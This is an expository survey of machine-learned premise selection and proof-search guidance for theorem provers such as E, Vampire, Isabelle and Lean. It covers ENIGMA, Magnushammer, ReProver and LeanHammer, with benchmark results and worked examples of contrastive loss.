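A ranked list can fill up with near-duplicates. Piotrowski and Urban (2020), in *Stateful Premise Selection by Recurrent Neural Networks*, give an example about ordered pairs: [x, y] belongs to the product of {z} and Y exactly when x = z and y is in Y. Decision trees ranked five premises at the top, including these three:

- {x, x} = {x}
- {x, x, y} = {x, y}
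- {x, x, y, z} = {x, y, z}

E got stuck on them. It found no proof from any top part of the ranking, even with more time.

Piotrowski and Urban instead treated premise selection as translation. Their recurrent network reads the theorem symbol by symbol and writes out a sequence of premise names. Its internal state changes after each name, so later choices depend on earlier ones. Holden and Korovin (2023), in *Graph Sequence Learning for Premise Selection*, write the probability of a sequence s₁, …, sₘ for a problem I as

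p(s₁, …, sₘ | I) = p(s₁ | I) · p(s₂ | s₁, I) · … · p(sₘ | sₘ₋₁, …, s₁, I)

Once the network has chosen the first of the three lemmas above, the probability of the second can fall. The network also produces several alternative sequences. The fifth sequence for the example contained the definition of {z}, the fact about {x, x} and the lemma on membership in a product, and E proved the theorem from these.

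On 310 test theorems, the network's suggestions led to proofs of 40%, compared with 31% for decision trees with lists of the same lengths. The decision trees found more of the premises in known proofs, so the network's advantage probably came from the variety of its lists. A serious limitation is that the network identifies premises only by name, so it cannot suggest one that was absent from its training data. The test left out theorems that needed such premises. The 2023 paper describes this selector, but the final schedule of proof attempts does not use it.

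### ENIGMA: learning inside the prover

Once premises are selected and the search begins, a saturation prover such as E must repeatedly choose which clause to combine with those it has already processed. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024) points out that a perfect choice would pick only clauses of the final proof, so no search would be needed.

*ENIGMA* (2017) introduced a system of the same name that trains a model to choose which clause E processes next. After a successful search, E lists the clauses it processed. Those in the final proof become positive examples and the rest negative ones. *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance* (Jakubův and Urban, 2019) tested a version in which decision trees classify each new clause as useful or useless, and E prefers the useful ones. The best results came when the model made about half the choices and E's usual rules made the other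 half.

A selector and ENIGMA both estimate relevance to the goal. A selector ranks existing library statements once, while ENIGMA scores thousands of new clauses per second as E derives them, so its model must be fast. If the selector leaves out a premise, E can't use it during that run, whereas a clause that ENIGMA scores badly is just processed later.

Jakubův and colleagues show how this works in a proof that for every natural number l there is a larger prime. E received 328 facts and the negated goal, that some l has no larger prime. In simplified form, the proof uses two lemmas: every number from 1 to l divides l!, the product of those numbers, and a number other than 1 that divides n does not divide n + 1. E combines them by replacing n with l! in the second lemma, which produces l! + 1, a term found in neither lemma. Any prime factor of l! + 1 must be larger than l, which contradicts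 the negated goal. Because the substitution produces l! + 1, ENIGMA only had to rank clauses so that E combined the right ones early. The search took 6 seconds and processed 734 clauses, and the final proof had 83 steps.

### Proving, training and proving again

Every new proof supplies training examples for the next model, so Jakubův and Urban alternated between proving and training in a loop. They gave E human-selected premises and 10 seconds per theorem. They ran it on the whole library, trained ENIGMA on the successful searches, ran E again with the new model, and added the new proofs to the training data.

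| Strategy | Theorems proved |
| --- | --- |
| E without learning | 14,933 |
| After one round of training | 20,366 |
| After two rounds | 22,839 |
| After three rounds | 23,467 |
| After four rounds | 23,753 |
| After four rounds, with deeper decision trees | 25,397 |

The first model learned only from theorems that E had already proved, so it could not have memorised proofs of the 6,215 others it helped E prove. Later rounds brought smaller gains. Deeper trees reduced E's speed from about 5,700 to 3,900 clauses per second, but better clause choices more than made up for this.

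From April 2020 to September 2021, the team ran a much larger version of the loop, which eventually trained on over three million proofs. By then the loop included graph networks, which are slow. The number of derived clauses also typically grows with the square of the number processed, so Goertzel, Chvalovský and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance*, added two fast filters. One sets aside a new clause if the two clauses E combined to make it are unlikely to produce anything useful. The other uses decision trees to reject poor clauses before the graph network scores the rest on graphics processors.

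To prove that the closure of the rationals between a and b is the interval [a, b], for example, the prover E derived about 400,000 clauses. The first filter set aside 133,869. A logical test for redundancy removed 83,871 and the decision trees rejected 64,364, which left 125,489 for the graph network. E processed 4,883 clauses, and the proof used 359 steps.

Deepire, a similar extension of Vampire, instead saves time by ignoring the content of a clause. According to *Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer* (2021), it scores only the clause's derivation, which consists of the axioms the clause comes from and the rules that produced it. In a 504-second search for a theorem about infinite ordinals, this scoring took only 18 seconds.

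### Leaving out the names

The 2019 version of ENIGMA used the names of symbols, so what it learned about one operation did not carry over to a new one. *ENIGMA Anonymous* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2020) removed the names. For decision trees, it replaced every function symbol with a label that gives only its number of arguments. Addition and multiplication both become "f2", so the laws x + y = y + x and x · y = y · x look identical. The program partly recovers the lost information from statistics such as how often each variable and symbol occurs.

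Graph networks avoid the confusion between symbols. Addition and multiplication have separate, unnamed nodes, which the network distinguishes by their connections to the rest of the problem. For instance, a problem may include a distributive law, in which the two operations have different roles.

E proved slightly fewer theorems without the names. After three rounds, it proved 24,347 theorems within 10 seconds each using anonymous decision trees and 23,262 using a graph network, compared with 25,397 for the best version that used names.

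### The 2023 result

For the final test in the hammer setting, Jakubův and colleagues set aside 2,896 theorems, about 5% of the library. They trained on 90% and used the remaining 5% to plan a schedule of 95 short runs, each combining a premise list with a prover configuration. Within 420 seconds, the schedule proved 1,690 of the held-out theorems, or 58.4%, compared with 40.6% for all 14 methods of 2013 together in the same time. The strongest single method proved 1,178 in 30 seconds, which is 40.7% (the paper prints 39.5%) and about the same as the combined 2013 result. In 2014 Urban had offered to bet up to 10,000 euros on several predictions, including that 60% would be provable by 2024. Jakubův and colleagues describe this part of the bet as largely completed.

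The two experiments also differed in hardware and training data. The 420 seconds count only processor time, but the newer system also used four graphics cards. In 2013 the selectors learned only from proofs earlier in the library, as they would in real use, whereas most of the 2023 selectors could also learn from later ones. Access to later proofs probably made little difference. When one version of naive Bayes had to ignore proofs that used later facts, its recall@100 fell only from 83.5% to 82.7%.

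Much of the improvement was possible without ENIGMA guiding the search. On the theorems used for planning, Jakubův and colleagues gave several provers the same pool of premise lists and found the best 420-second schedule for each. E with its standard settings proved 49.4%, Vampire 53.0%, and ENIGMA with graph networks 57.7%. Better premise lists and a newer version of Vampire account for roughly 12 of the 17 points gained since 2013. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the schedules after seeing the results. ENIGMA also contributed indirectly by finding many of the proofs the selectors learned from.

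### Why 58.4% and 75% are hard to compare

When human-selected premises were also allowed, the proportion of theorems proved rose from 56.2% in 2013 to 75.5%. The 75.5% counts every theorem that any method proved during 17 months of experiments, with no overall time limit and extra attempts on the theorems that remained. The 58.4% comes from one 420-second schedule on held-out theorems, so the 17-point gap can't be read as the share of theorems that fail because the selector missed a lemma. With more methods and more time, the team proved over 62.7% of the theorems used for planning, still with machine-selected premises.

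The 75.5% also includes theorems that the provers could prove only with machine-selected premises. For example, a theorem about prime divisors of Fibonacci numbers has a 122-line human proof by induction, which the provers could not reproduce. A selector found an earlier lemma about greatest common divisors of Fibonacci numbers, and ENIGMA proved the theorem from that lemma.

Two results with the same time limit give a fairer comparison. In 30 seconds, the strongest single version of ENIGMA proved 56.4% of held-out theorems from human-selected premises, while the strongest one with machine-selected premises proved 40.7%. The difference is still about 16 points, so selection clearly matters, but the two versions also had different models and training data. Measuring the effect of selection directly requires sorting individual failures by cause, as Zhu and colleagues did for LeanHammer.

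### New theorems, and other libraries

Jakubův and colleagues then tested ENIGMA on 13,370 theorems from 242 articles that Mizar users had added later. More than half of these theorems contain terms that did not exist in the older version. Given the premises used in the human proofs and 120 seconds, ENIGMA proved 5,934 theorems, and E with its standard settings proved 3,751. Both rates were lower than on the old library, but ENIGMA proved 58% more theorems than E, compared with 56% more before. The researchers attribute this to learning from the structure of problems without using the names in them. Because the premises came from human proofs, the test did not evaluate the selectors.

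This ability to handle new terms does not extend to other proof assistants' libraries. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) trained a graph-based model to guide Vampire on Mizar problems. In about 12 seconds per problem, Vampire proved 3,101 of 5,000 test problems with the model and 1,543 without it. Models trained on Isabelle or Rocq problems also helped Vampire on problems from the same library, but on problems from another library they usually made it perform worse than it did with no model.

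Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the models adapt to each hammer's translation of its library. For example, the Mizar and Isabelle translations express types differently, which gives the graphs different shapes. Examining individual problems did not show whether this is true. A single model trained on all the libraries together did almost as well as the separate ones, but took 17 days to train.

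### The remaining quarter

After the 2023 experiment, 14,163 theorems still had no automatic proof. In *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention*, Jakubův, Janota and Urban (2024) tried to prove them with cvc5, a prover that relies on instantiation rather than saturation. It replaces the variables in general statements with particular terms, then checks whether the resulting statements contradict each other. If they do not, it tries more terms.

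The results depend heavily on which terms cvc5 tries first, and hundreds of its settings affect that choice. A program called Grackle searched for good combinations of settings. It ran each known strategy on all the problems, then tuned that strategy's settings on the problems where it did best. The best new strategy solved 3,496 of 16,861 hard problems in 600 seconds, while the best of cvc5's competition strategies solved 3,059.

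cvc5 proved 3,021 of the 14,163 theorems, which raised the total for the library from 75.5% to 80.7%. Existing competition strategies could prove about half of these. The others needed new strategies, different translations into clauses or different premise lists. One of the newly proved theorems concerns 14 sets obtained from a single set by repeatedly taking closures and complements, and states that applying either operation to any of them gives one of the 14. The human proof takes 131 lines and involves many cases, which probably explains why the saturation provers had failed. Like the 75.5%, the new total combines results from many methods and time limits. The remaining 11,142 theorems still have no automatic proof.

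## Magnushammer and ReProver: matching goals and lemmas with neural networks

The recurrent network that Piotrowski and Urban tried on Mizar could suggest a lemma only if its training data contained that lemma's name, and MaSh gives new lemmas very low scores. Two systems from 2023 avoid this problem by working from the text of a lemma's statement, which is available as soon as a user has written it. *Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents a selector that passes the best lemmas straight to Isabelle's tactics. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) presents ReProver, a prover for Lean that adds the best lemmas to the input of a language model, which then writes the next tactic.

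### Ranking lemmas by embedding

Both systems use a transformer, the type of neural network on which current language models are built. It turns a text into an embedding, here a long vector of numbers. The selector embeds the goal and every available lemma, then ranks the lemmas by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|)

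The vector (3, 4) has similarity 1 with (6, 8), which points the same way, and similarity 0 with (4, −3), which is at right angles to it.

This method is fast because the program can embed the whole library once and store the results. A new goal then takes one pass through the network and one quick comparison per lemma. The drawback is that the network has to summarise each lemma without any information about the goal.

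Training adjusts the network so that a goal's embedding lies close to those of the lemmas its proof used, and far from the others. The usual way to do this is to minimise a quantity called the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives the version for cosine similarity. If s₀ is the similarity between a goal and a right lemma, and s₁, …, s_K are the similarities between the goal and K wrong ones, the loss for that goal is

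L = −ln [ exp(s₀/τ) / (exp(s₀/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)) ]

The fraction is the right lemma's share of the total. The loss is 0 when the share is 1 and grows without limit as the share approaches 0. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Mikuła and colleagues set it to 0.07.

Yang and colleagues' main example is the proof that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n. Partway through, the goal contains the remainder of k + 1 divided by k + 1, and the lemma needed next is `mod_self`, which states that n % n = 0. For illustration, the two wrong lemmas here are `mod_one` (n % 1 = 0) and `add_comm` (a + b = b + a), and the similarities below are invented.

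| Lemma | Similarity before training | exp(s/τ) | Similarity after training | exp(s/τ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `mod_self` (right) | 0.5 | 1,265 | 0.7 | 22,026 |
| `mod_one` (wrong) | 0.6 | 5,279 | 0.5 | 1,265 |
| `add_comm` (wrong) | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Share of `mod_self` | | 19% | | 95% |
| Loss | | 1.64 | | 0.06 |

Before training, `mod_one` has 81% of the total and `add_comm` has less than 0.1%, so lowering the similarity of `mod_one` slightly would reduce the loss over 1,200 times as much as lowering that of `add_comm` by the same amount. The network learns mostly from wrong lemmas that look right, so the training data needs to include some. With τ = 1, the three shares would be 36%, 40% and 24%, and `add_comm`, though obviously irrelevant, would influence training about 60% as much as `mod_one`.

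Comparing each goal with the whole library during training would be too slow, so Mikuła and colleagues process 256 goals at a time. They pair each goal with one lemma from its proof and add 768 lemmas that none of those proofs used. For each goal, the paired lemma counts as right and the other 1,023 count as wrong, although some of these are useful because popular lemmas appear in many proofs. When Zhu and colleagues later trained LeanHammer's selector, they excluded lemmas known to be useful for a goal from those counted as wrong.

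### Magnushammer's two stages

An Isabelle goal in these experiments typically had 30,000 to 50,000 available lemmas. Magnushammer's selection stage picks the 1,024 with the highest cosine similarity to the goal. In the reranking stage, the network takes the goal and one of these lemmas as a single input and outputs the probability that the lemma is relevant. This lets it relate individual parts of the two statements, for example by checking whether one side of an equation matches a term in the goal. Reranking is much slower than selection because it needs a separate pass for each of the 1,024 lemmas, and the program cannot compute the scores in advance.

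For each correct pair of goal and lemma, the reranker also trains on 15 wrong lemmas that the selection stage ranked highly. It therefore learns to correct that stage's errors, much as the decision trees in the Mizar experiment learned to correct those of the nearest-neighbour method. Reranking gives a small improvement, raising the share of test theorems proved by a model with 38 million parameters from 54.2% to 56.3%.

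Magnushammer then tries 36 Isabelle tactics, including `auto`, `simp`, `metis` and `smt`. It runs each tactic with the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 lemmas on the list, plus three lengths in between. These 14 lengths give 504 attempts, each limited to two seconds. If an attempt closes the goal, Isabelle has already checked the proof, so it doesn't need to be reconstructed.

Mikuła and colleagues describe Magnushammer as working without external provers, but some of the tactics it uses contain provers. The tactic `metis` translates the goal with the same code as Sledgehammer and then runs the Metis prover, as *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) explains, and `smt` calls a solver such as Z3. In Sledgehammer, a separate round of external proving also cuts the list of lemmas down to those the proof needs. Magnushammer omits this round, so its proofs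 tend to cite more lemmas. For one theorem about rings, Sledgehammer's proof cites two lemmas and Magnushammer's cites eight.

### Training data and model size

The training data consist of 4.4 million goal-lemma pairs, containing 433,000 different lemmas. About 1.1 million pairs come from human proofs in Isabelle's standard library and the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large collection of proofs by Isabelle users. Running Sledgehammer on goals inside those proofs produced the other 3.3 million and took 150,000 hours of processor time.

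A lemma that the human author did not use may still lead to a proof, but training on the human proof would wrongly treat it as irrelevant. Machine-found proofs correct some of these errors by using such lemmas. The 38-million-parameter model did almost as well with human proofs alone, though, proving 54.0% of the test theorems instead of 56.3%.

The networks have 38 or 86 million parameters, which is small for language models. Mikuła and colleagues first trained them to predict text from GitHub and scientific papers. Further training on about 4,000 goal–lemma pairs was enough to prove 39.2% of the test theorems, compared with 16.8% without the earlier training. With all the data, the benefit of the earlier training shrank to about three percentage points. A single-layer network with 920,000 parameters and no earlier training reached 40.7%.

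### Results against Sledgehammer

The main test used 1,000 theorems from PISA, a benchmark of problems from the Archive of Formal Proofs. Mikuła and colleagues removed these theorems from the training data. Every method had to prove each theorem in a single step.

| Source of the lemmas | Theorems proved |
| --- | --- |
| BM25 (text search without learning) | 30.6% |
| TF-IDF (text search without learning) | 31.8% |
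| OpenAI's general-purpose text embeddings | 36.1% |
| Sledgehammer | 38.3% |
| Magnushammer, 86 million parameters | 59.5% |

Apart from Sledgehammer, all these methods used the same tactics and time limits, so the differences between them come from the ranking. Replacing BM25 with the trained networks almost doubled the number of proofs. With no lemmas, the tactics proved just under 10%.

Magnushammer proved 34.0% of the test half of miniF2F, a set of 488 problems at the level of high-school mathematics competitions. Sledgehammer proved 10.4% by itself and 20.9% with additional heuristics.

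Magnushammer's advantage over Sledgehammer probably comes from the quality of its premise lists, not from bypassing the external provers. With BM25's lists, the same tactics proved fewer of the PISA theorems than Sledgehammer did.

### Compute and time limits

Mikuła and colleagues measure computing effort as the number of parallel attempts multiplied by the time limit. For Magnushammer in the main test, this is 36 × 14 × 2, or about 1,000 processor-seconds per theorem, which could take two minutes on an eight-core laptop. They estimate Sledgehammer's effort as 10 cores for 30 seconds, or 300 processor-seconds. However, Sledgehammer's 38.3% combines several runs with different settings, so its real total was higher.

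Magnushammer also did better than Sledgehammer at every budget tested, including when Sledgehammer's time limit was raised to as much as 80 seconds. Extra time helped Sledgehammer little. The budget measure leaves out the neural network's computation, which ran on Google's specialised processors during the tests. Without reranking, an ordinary processor is enough, and the smaller model's 54.2% is still well ahead of Sledgehammer.

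Jiang (2023) announced the system in *New paper* on a forum for Lean users. Jason Rute, who had worked on language models for Lean, replied that the comparison was "messy" because he thought only one of the tools used a graphics processor. But he concluded from the range of budgets that far more computing power would probably not help Sledgehammer much.

Sledgehammer's success rate depends heavily on the set-up. In an earlier experiment on PISA, from the paper that introduced the prover Thor, Sledgehammer proved only 25.7% of theorems with 120 seconds for each. The evidence that Magnushammer proves more is strong, but the exact margin of 21 points applies only to the settings in which it was measured.

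### Replacing Sledgehammer inside Thor

In *Thor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) combined a language model with Sledgehammer and left the choice of lemmas to Sledgehammer, because the model was bad at it. The model's steps advanced the proof only 1.9% of the time when they cited lemmas, compared with 28.2% when they didn't. Before training, Jiang and colleagues put a special marker in place of every proof step that Sledgehammer could do, so the model learned when to call Sledgehammer and didn't have to learn which lemmas to cite.

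In a proof that √2 is irrational, for instance, the model writes the mathematical steps, such as showing that a is even and then writing a = 2c. When it expects that Sledgehammer can justify a step, it outputs the marker. Thor proved 57.0% of its PISA test theorems. The language model alone proved 39.0%, and the model and Sledgehammer, run separately, proved 48.8% between them. The other 8.2% that Thor proved needed both in the same proof. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model on the original steps, so that it also had to learn which lemmas to cite, the rate fell to 55.4%.

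Mikuła and colleagues then replaced Sledgehammer with Magnushammer, which raised the rate from 57.0% to 71.0% on PISA and from 29.9% to 37.3% on miniF2F. Better lemmas are probably a large part of the reason, but the experiment changed several other things as well:

- The language model was new and much smaller than Thor's, which had 700 million parameters.
- Each proof step had a limit of 2 seconds instead of 10.
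- Magnushammer could return up to two unfinished goals for the search to continue from, whereas Sledgehammer either finished a goal or failed.

Both versions had 500 seconds per theorem and could query the language model 300 times, though Magnushammer's time limit assumes that its attempts run in parallel. The two papers also describe the test set differently. Mikuła and colleagues say they used the same 1,000 problems as the Thor experiment, while Jiang and colleagues say they chose 3,000. For all these reasons, the 14-point gain shows what the new combination could do but doesn't isolate the effect of the selector.

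### ReProver: lemmas in the input of a language model

Language models for Lean had previously worked from the goal alone, so they could use `mod_self` only if they had memorized its name from the training data. ReProver retrieves lemmas for the current goal and adds their statements to the model's input. Yang and colleagues also published LeanDojo, the tools they used to train and test ReProver. LeanDojo records which lemmas each tactic uses and where the library defines them. It also lets a program run tactics in Lean and get back the resulting goals.

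The LeanDojo benchmark contains 98,734 theorems from Mathlib and 130,262 premises. Like MaSh, ReProver considers only the premises accessible from the current theorem. LeanDojo identifies these premises from the files' imports, and a theorem has 33,160 of them on average.

ReProver's retriever ranks these premises by cosine similarity and has no reranking stage. Each training example includes three wrong lemmas, one of them from the same file as the right lemma, because near misses often come from that file. On test theorems, the right premises for the next tactic appeared among the first ten suggestions 38.4% of the time (recall@10). Recall@10 fell to 33.1% when training left out the wrong lemmas from the same file, and to 36.2% when the retriever could suggest inaccessible premises. BM25 reached 17.2%.

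Yang and colleagues trained ReProver's retriever with a loss that adds up squared errors, rather than with InfoNCE. The target similarity is 1 for right lemmas and 0 for wrong ones. In the example above, the similarities before training (0.5, 0.6 and 0.1) give a squared error of 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.62. Suppose the right lemma instead has similarity 0.2 and both wrong ones have 0. The ranking is now perfect, but the squared error is slightly worse, at 0.64. InfoNCE falls from 1.64 to 0.11 because it depends on the differences between similarities, which determine the ranking. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the squared-error loss is one reason ReProver's retriever did worse than their own inside a Lean hammer.

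The retriever finds 100 premises, but only 10 to 15 fit into the language model's input together with the goal. The model, which has 299 million parameters, writes 64 candidate tactics. Lean runs them, and a search program continues from the most promising results until it finds a proof or ten minutes have passed. Training took five days on one graphics processor.

### Theorems that need unseen lemmas

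Similar theorems in Mathlib often have nearly identical proofs. Yang and colleagues show two theorems about quaternions that both have the proof `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. If a random split puts one in the training data and the other in the test, the model can succeed by repeating a proof it has already seen. Magnushammer's test has the same weakness, because PISA's problems were selected at random from the Archive of Formal Proofs.

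Yang and colleagues therefore made a second split, in which the known proof of every test theorem uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. The lemma `conj_mul` appears in both quaternion proofs, so if one of them is in the training data, the other must be too. This split tests whether a prover can find and apply a lemma without any example of its use, as it would have to do with a newly added lemma.

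| Prover | Random split | Split with unseen premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `tidy`, a Lean tactic without learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 (2023), without special training | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver's model without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

ReProver's success rate is about half as high on the harder split, but having less to copy explains only part of the drop. The rate for `tidy`, which cannot memorise anything, fell even more steeply, so the theorems in this split must also be harder in other ways. For one thing, every known proof in this split cites a lemma, whereas some theorems in the random split need none.

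Retrieval added 3.6 percentage points on the random split and 3.1 on the harder one, or about 70 and 60 extra proofs on tests of 2,000 theorems each. On the Lean 4 version of the benchmark, the gains were 4.1 and 3.7 points. In absolute terms, retrieval helped no more on the harder split, even though it should matter most for unseen lemmas. One likely reason is that the retriever did worse on that split, with a recall@10 of 27.6%.

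Even without retrieval, the model proved 23.2% of these theorems. It may have found proofs that avoid the unseen lemma, or used tactics such as `simp`, which apply many library lemmas automatically. It may also have guessed some lemma names, since Mathlib's names follow conventions.

Other names are practically impossible to guess. ReProver solved an undergraduate textbook exercise, which asks for a proof that the product of the non-zero elements of a finite field is −1, with a single reference to the library theorem `finite_field.prod_univ_units_id_eq_neg_one`. The version without retrieval did not find this proof.

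### Tactics and language models as users of lemmas

Better suggestions made a much larger difference to Magnushammer than to ReProver, although their proof rates come from different libraries and cannot be compared directly. A plausible explanation is that most of Isabelle's tactics can use only a limited set of standard lemmas beyond those they are given, so they can prove little without a selector, while ReProver's language model has memorised many lemma names and can often work without suggestions.

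The two systems also use rankings differently. Magnushammer has to finish the proof with one tactic, so its list must include every necessary lemma, and long lists are useful. In one series of tests, the 86-million-parameter model proved 39.8% of the theorems with at most 16 lemmas per attempt and 55.6% with at most 256. ReProver needs lemmas only for the next step and can retrieve new ones after each tactic, but its model can take in only 10 to 15 at a time, so a lemma ranked 20th is left out.

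A tactic uses a lemma in a fixed way, whereas a language model can leave it out or apply it in different ways, for example by rewriting a term from left to right. To keep the model from relying completely on the retrieved premises, Yang and colleagues randomly removed half of them during training. The model still has to write a tactic that works, and it can fail by misapplying a correct lemma.

### Later systems

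Language models have since become far better at writing proofs, so these proof rates are now of historical interest, but both designs remain in use. Zhu and colleagues extended the methods of Magnushammer and ReProver to build LeanHammer's selector. They left out the reranker because it didn't improve results in early tests. A hammer can tolerate some irrelevant lemmas, so the exact order within a list of 16 or more matters little. Lean Copilot (2024) retrieves lemmas for a tactic-writing model, as ReProver does, but users can call it from within Lean.

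Magnushammer also inspired the version of Sledgehammer that passes lemmas directly to tactics. Isabelle's *tactic hammer documentation (from Jasmin)* lists 13 tactics that Sledgehammer can run alongside its external provers. This option is experimental and off by default. *Sledgehammering Without ATPs* recommends passing tactics at most a few dozen lemmas, because they handle long lists less well than external provers do.

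*Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) describes an Isabelle prover that, like Magnushammer, retrieves lemmas by embedding and then scores each one jointly with the goal. The prover gives the results to a language model as hints, so the model can still succeed if retrieval misses a lemma. *PROMISE* (2026) also combines retrieval with step-by-step proof search, and tests this on 223 theorems from the verification of the seL4 microkernel. The seL4 proof files contain about 67,000 theorems and lemmas, many about the kernel's own data structures and operations.

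## LeanHammer: how many failures are due to missing lemmas

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues released LeanHammer, the first general-purpose hammer for Lean. They built it largely from existing tools and trained a new selector, LeanPremise, to supply the lemmas. They also repeated their tests with ground-truth premises, which makes it possible to estimate how many failures better lemma selection would have prevented.

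### Why Lean got a hammer so late

Isabelle had had a hammer for 18 years by then, and HOL Light and Mizar also had hammers. Among proof assistants with dependent types, only Rocq had one. A dependent type is a type that mentions a value. In Lean, `BitVec n` is the type of strings of n bits, and joining a `BitVec n` to a `BitVec m` gives a `BitVec (n + m)`. Zipperposition, the external prover that LeanHammer calls, accepts only simple types, which can't mention values. A translator can treat `BitVec 4` as an indivisible type, but it can't directly pass on a lemma about `BitVec n` for every n.

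The translator must first specialise general lemmas such as `mul_comm`, which states that xy = yx in every commutative structure. This step is called monomorphization. If a goal involves both integers and real numbers, the translator needs one copy of the lemma for each. If it makes the wrong copies, the prover can't use the lemma even though the selector found it.

Lean's kernel also treats some expressions that look different as equal, because unfolding a definition turns one into the other. An external prover treats them as unrelated unless the translator unfolds the right definition.

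Empty types cause a subtler problem. Lean allows types with no elements, whereas the provers' standard input format assumes that every type has at least one. Under that assumption, "every x has property P" implies "some x has property P", which is false for an empty type. Vampire-Hammer, a newer tool described in *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026), handles this by briefly looking for an element of each type. If it finds none, it lets Vampire assume that one exists. If the resulting proof relies on this assumption, Vampire-Hammer must also prove the goal for the case where the type is empty.

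### One goal through the pipeline

The earlier example theorem states that y equals the greatest common divisor of x and y, up to a factor such as −1, exactly when y divides x. LeanHammer sends this goal to a server, where LeanPremise embeds it and compares it with the embeddings of the available premises, typically about 70,000. This takes about a second. The best 32 premises go to Aesop, which controls the rest of the search.

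Aesop builds a tree of goals by applying rules, starting with its built-in ones. LeanHammer adds a rule for each of the 32 premises, which applies that premise directly to the goal and has an assumed success rate of 20%. Another rule, with an assumed success rate of 10%, calls Lean-auto, which translates the goal and the top 16 premises for the external prover Zipperposition. Aesop therefore tries the quick direct applications before Zipperposition.

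In the direction that assumes "y divides x", Aesop applies the 18th premise directly, which leaves two goals. The first, that the greatest common divisor of x and y divides y, is the 4th premise on the list, so Aesop closes it at once. The second, that y divides the greatest common divisor, follows from the lemma that anything dividing both x and y divides their greatest common divisor, provided that y divides itself.

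The human proof cites a lemma for that last fact, but LeanPremise did not suggest the lemma. Zipperposition derives the fact from two lemmas on the list: y is equal to itself up to a factor, and elements that are equal up to a factor divide each other. Duper, the prover that runs inside Lean, then finds a proof from the three lemmas Zipperposition used.

### What LeanPremise learns from

The training data contain 5.8 million goal-premise pairs from the proofs of about 206,000 Mathlib theorems. Zhu and colleagues took goals from the start of proofs and from the points between tactics. They paired each goal with every premise used in the theorem's whole proof, about 12 on average. In preliminary tests, this worked better than using only the premises that the rest of the proof needed.

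LeanHammer's training data also include premises that the human author of a proof never typed. For example, one theorem in algebraic geometry states that a point x lies in the domain of a rational map f exactly when some partial map that represents f is defined at x. Its one-line proof cites a lemma about open sets and calls Lean's simplifier, `simp`, with the lemma `and_comm`. Lean's record of the finished proof contains other premises too, including `exists_exists_and_eq_and`, which `simp` found automatically. An external prover cannot call `simp`, so it may need that lemma. ReProver's training data would not include it, because they list only the premises written out in the next tactic.

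The extraction program found 12 premises for this theorem and kept four. It drops 479 basic facts of logic that are relevant to almost every goal but useless to the hammer. It also adds definitions that the author named in a `simp` or `rw` call, since a step that only unfolds a definition may not appear in the finished proof.

Finally, the program writes all names in full and turns off mathematical notation. For example, the imaginary unit, which may appear as `I` in a file, becomes `Complex.I`, and ℕ becomes `Nat`. A statement then produces the same text whatever abbreviations its file uses. When a user calls LeanPremise, it processes their new lemmas in the same way, so it can suggest them without retraining.

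### Correct lemmas that look like wrong ones

LeanPremise uses contrastive training, as Magnushammer does, with batches of 256 goals and 1,024 premises. In such training, some of the premises treated as wrong for a goal are actually correct.

In an invented example, a goal's paired premise has similarity 0.7 to it, another correct premise also has 0.7, and a wrong one has 0.5. At the temperature Zhu and colleagues used, 0.05, the paired premise has 49.5% of the total, and training would push the other correct premise away from the goal. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues exclude every other premise known to be correct for the goal from the total, a step called masking. The paired premise's share then rises to 98.2%, and training pushes only the wrong premise away.

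The formula they give for this loss contains a mistake. It reads

L = (1/B) Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / [exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σₚ exp(sᵢₚ/τ)]

where B is the number of goals, sᵢ is the similarity of goal i to its paired premise, and the inner sum runs over the wrong premises p. This is the average share of the right premises. Training minimises the loss, so it would make that share as small as possible and teach the network to rank right premises last. The fraction needs −ln in front of it, as in the InfoNCE loss. The version that Zhu and colleagues published at the ICLR 2026 conference has the same formula. It is almost certainly a misprint, because the trained networks do rank the right premises high.

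Masking helped only slightly. On a separate set of Mathlib theorems, it raised the medium-sized model's recall@32 from 69.6% to 71.9% and the full pipeline's proof rate from 34.4% to 34.6%. Adding randomly chosen wrong premises to each batch raised recall@32 by 12.4 points but the proof rate by only 1.6 points. Another Lean selector, DAPS, has higher reported recall than LeanPremise, but these results suggest that even a large improvement in recall may add few proofs.

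### The Mathlib test

Zhu and colleagues tested four versions of LeanHammer on 500 random held-out Mathlib theorems: the full pipeline, one without the external prover, one without Aesop, and one that used both but did not turn premises into Aesop rules. The last column counts a theorem as proved if any version succeeded.

| Source of premises | Recall@32 | Full pipeline | All versions combined |
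| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| ReProver's retriever | 38.7% | 12.0% | 22.3% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise, 82 million parameters | 72.7% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| LeanPremise or MePo | – | 35.9% | 37.6% |
| Ground truth | – | 41.0% | 43.0% |

With all versions combined, ground-truth premises raise the proof rate from 16.9% to 43.0%, a gain of 26.1 points. LeanPremise achieves 63% of that gain, raising the rate by 16.4 points to 33.3%. MePo, which uses no training, achieves 41% of the ground-truth gain.

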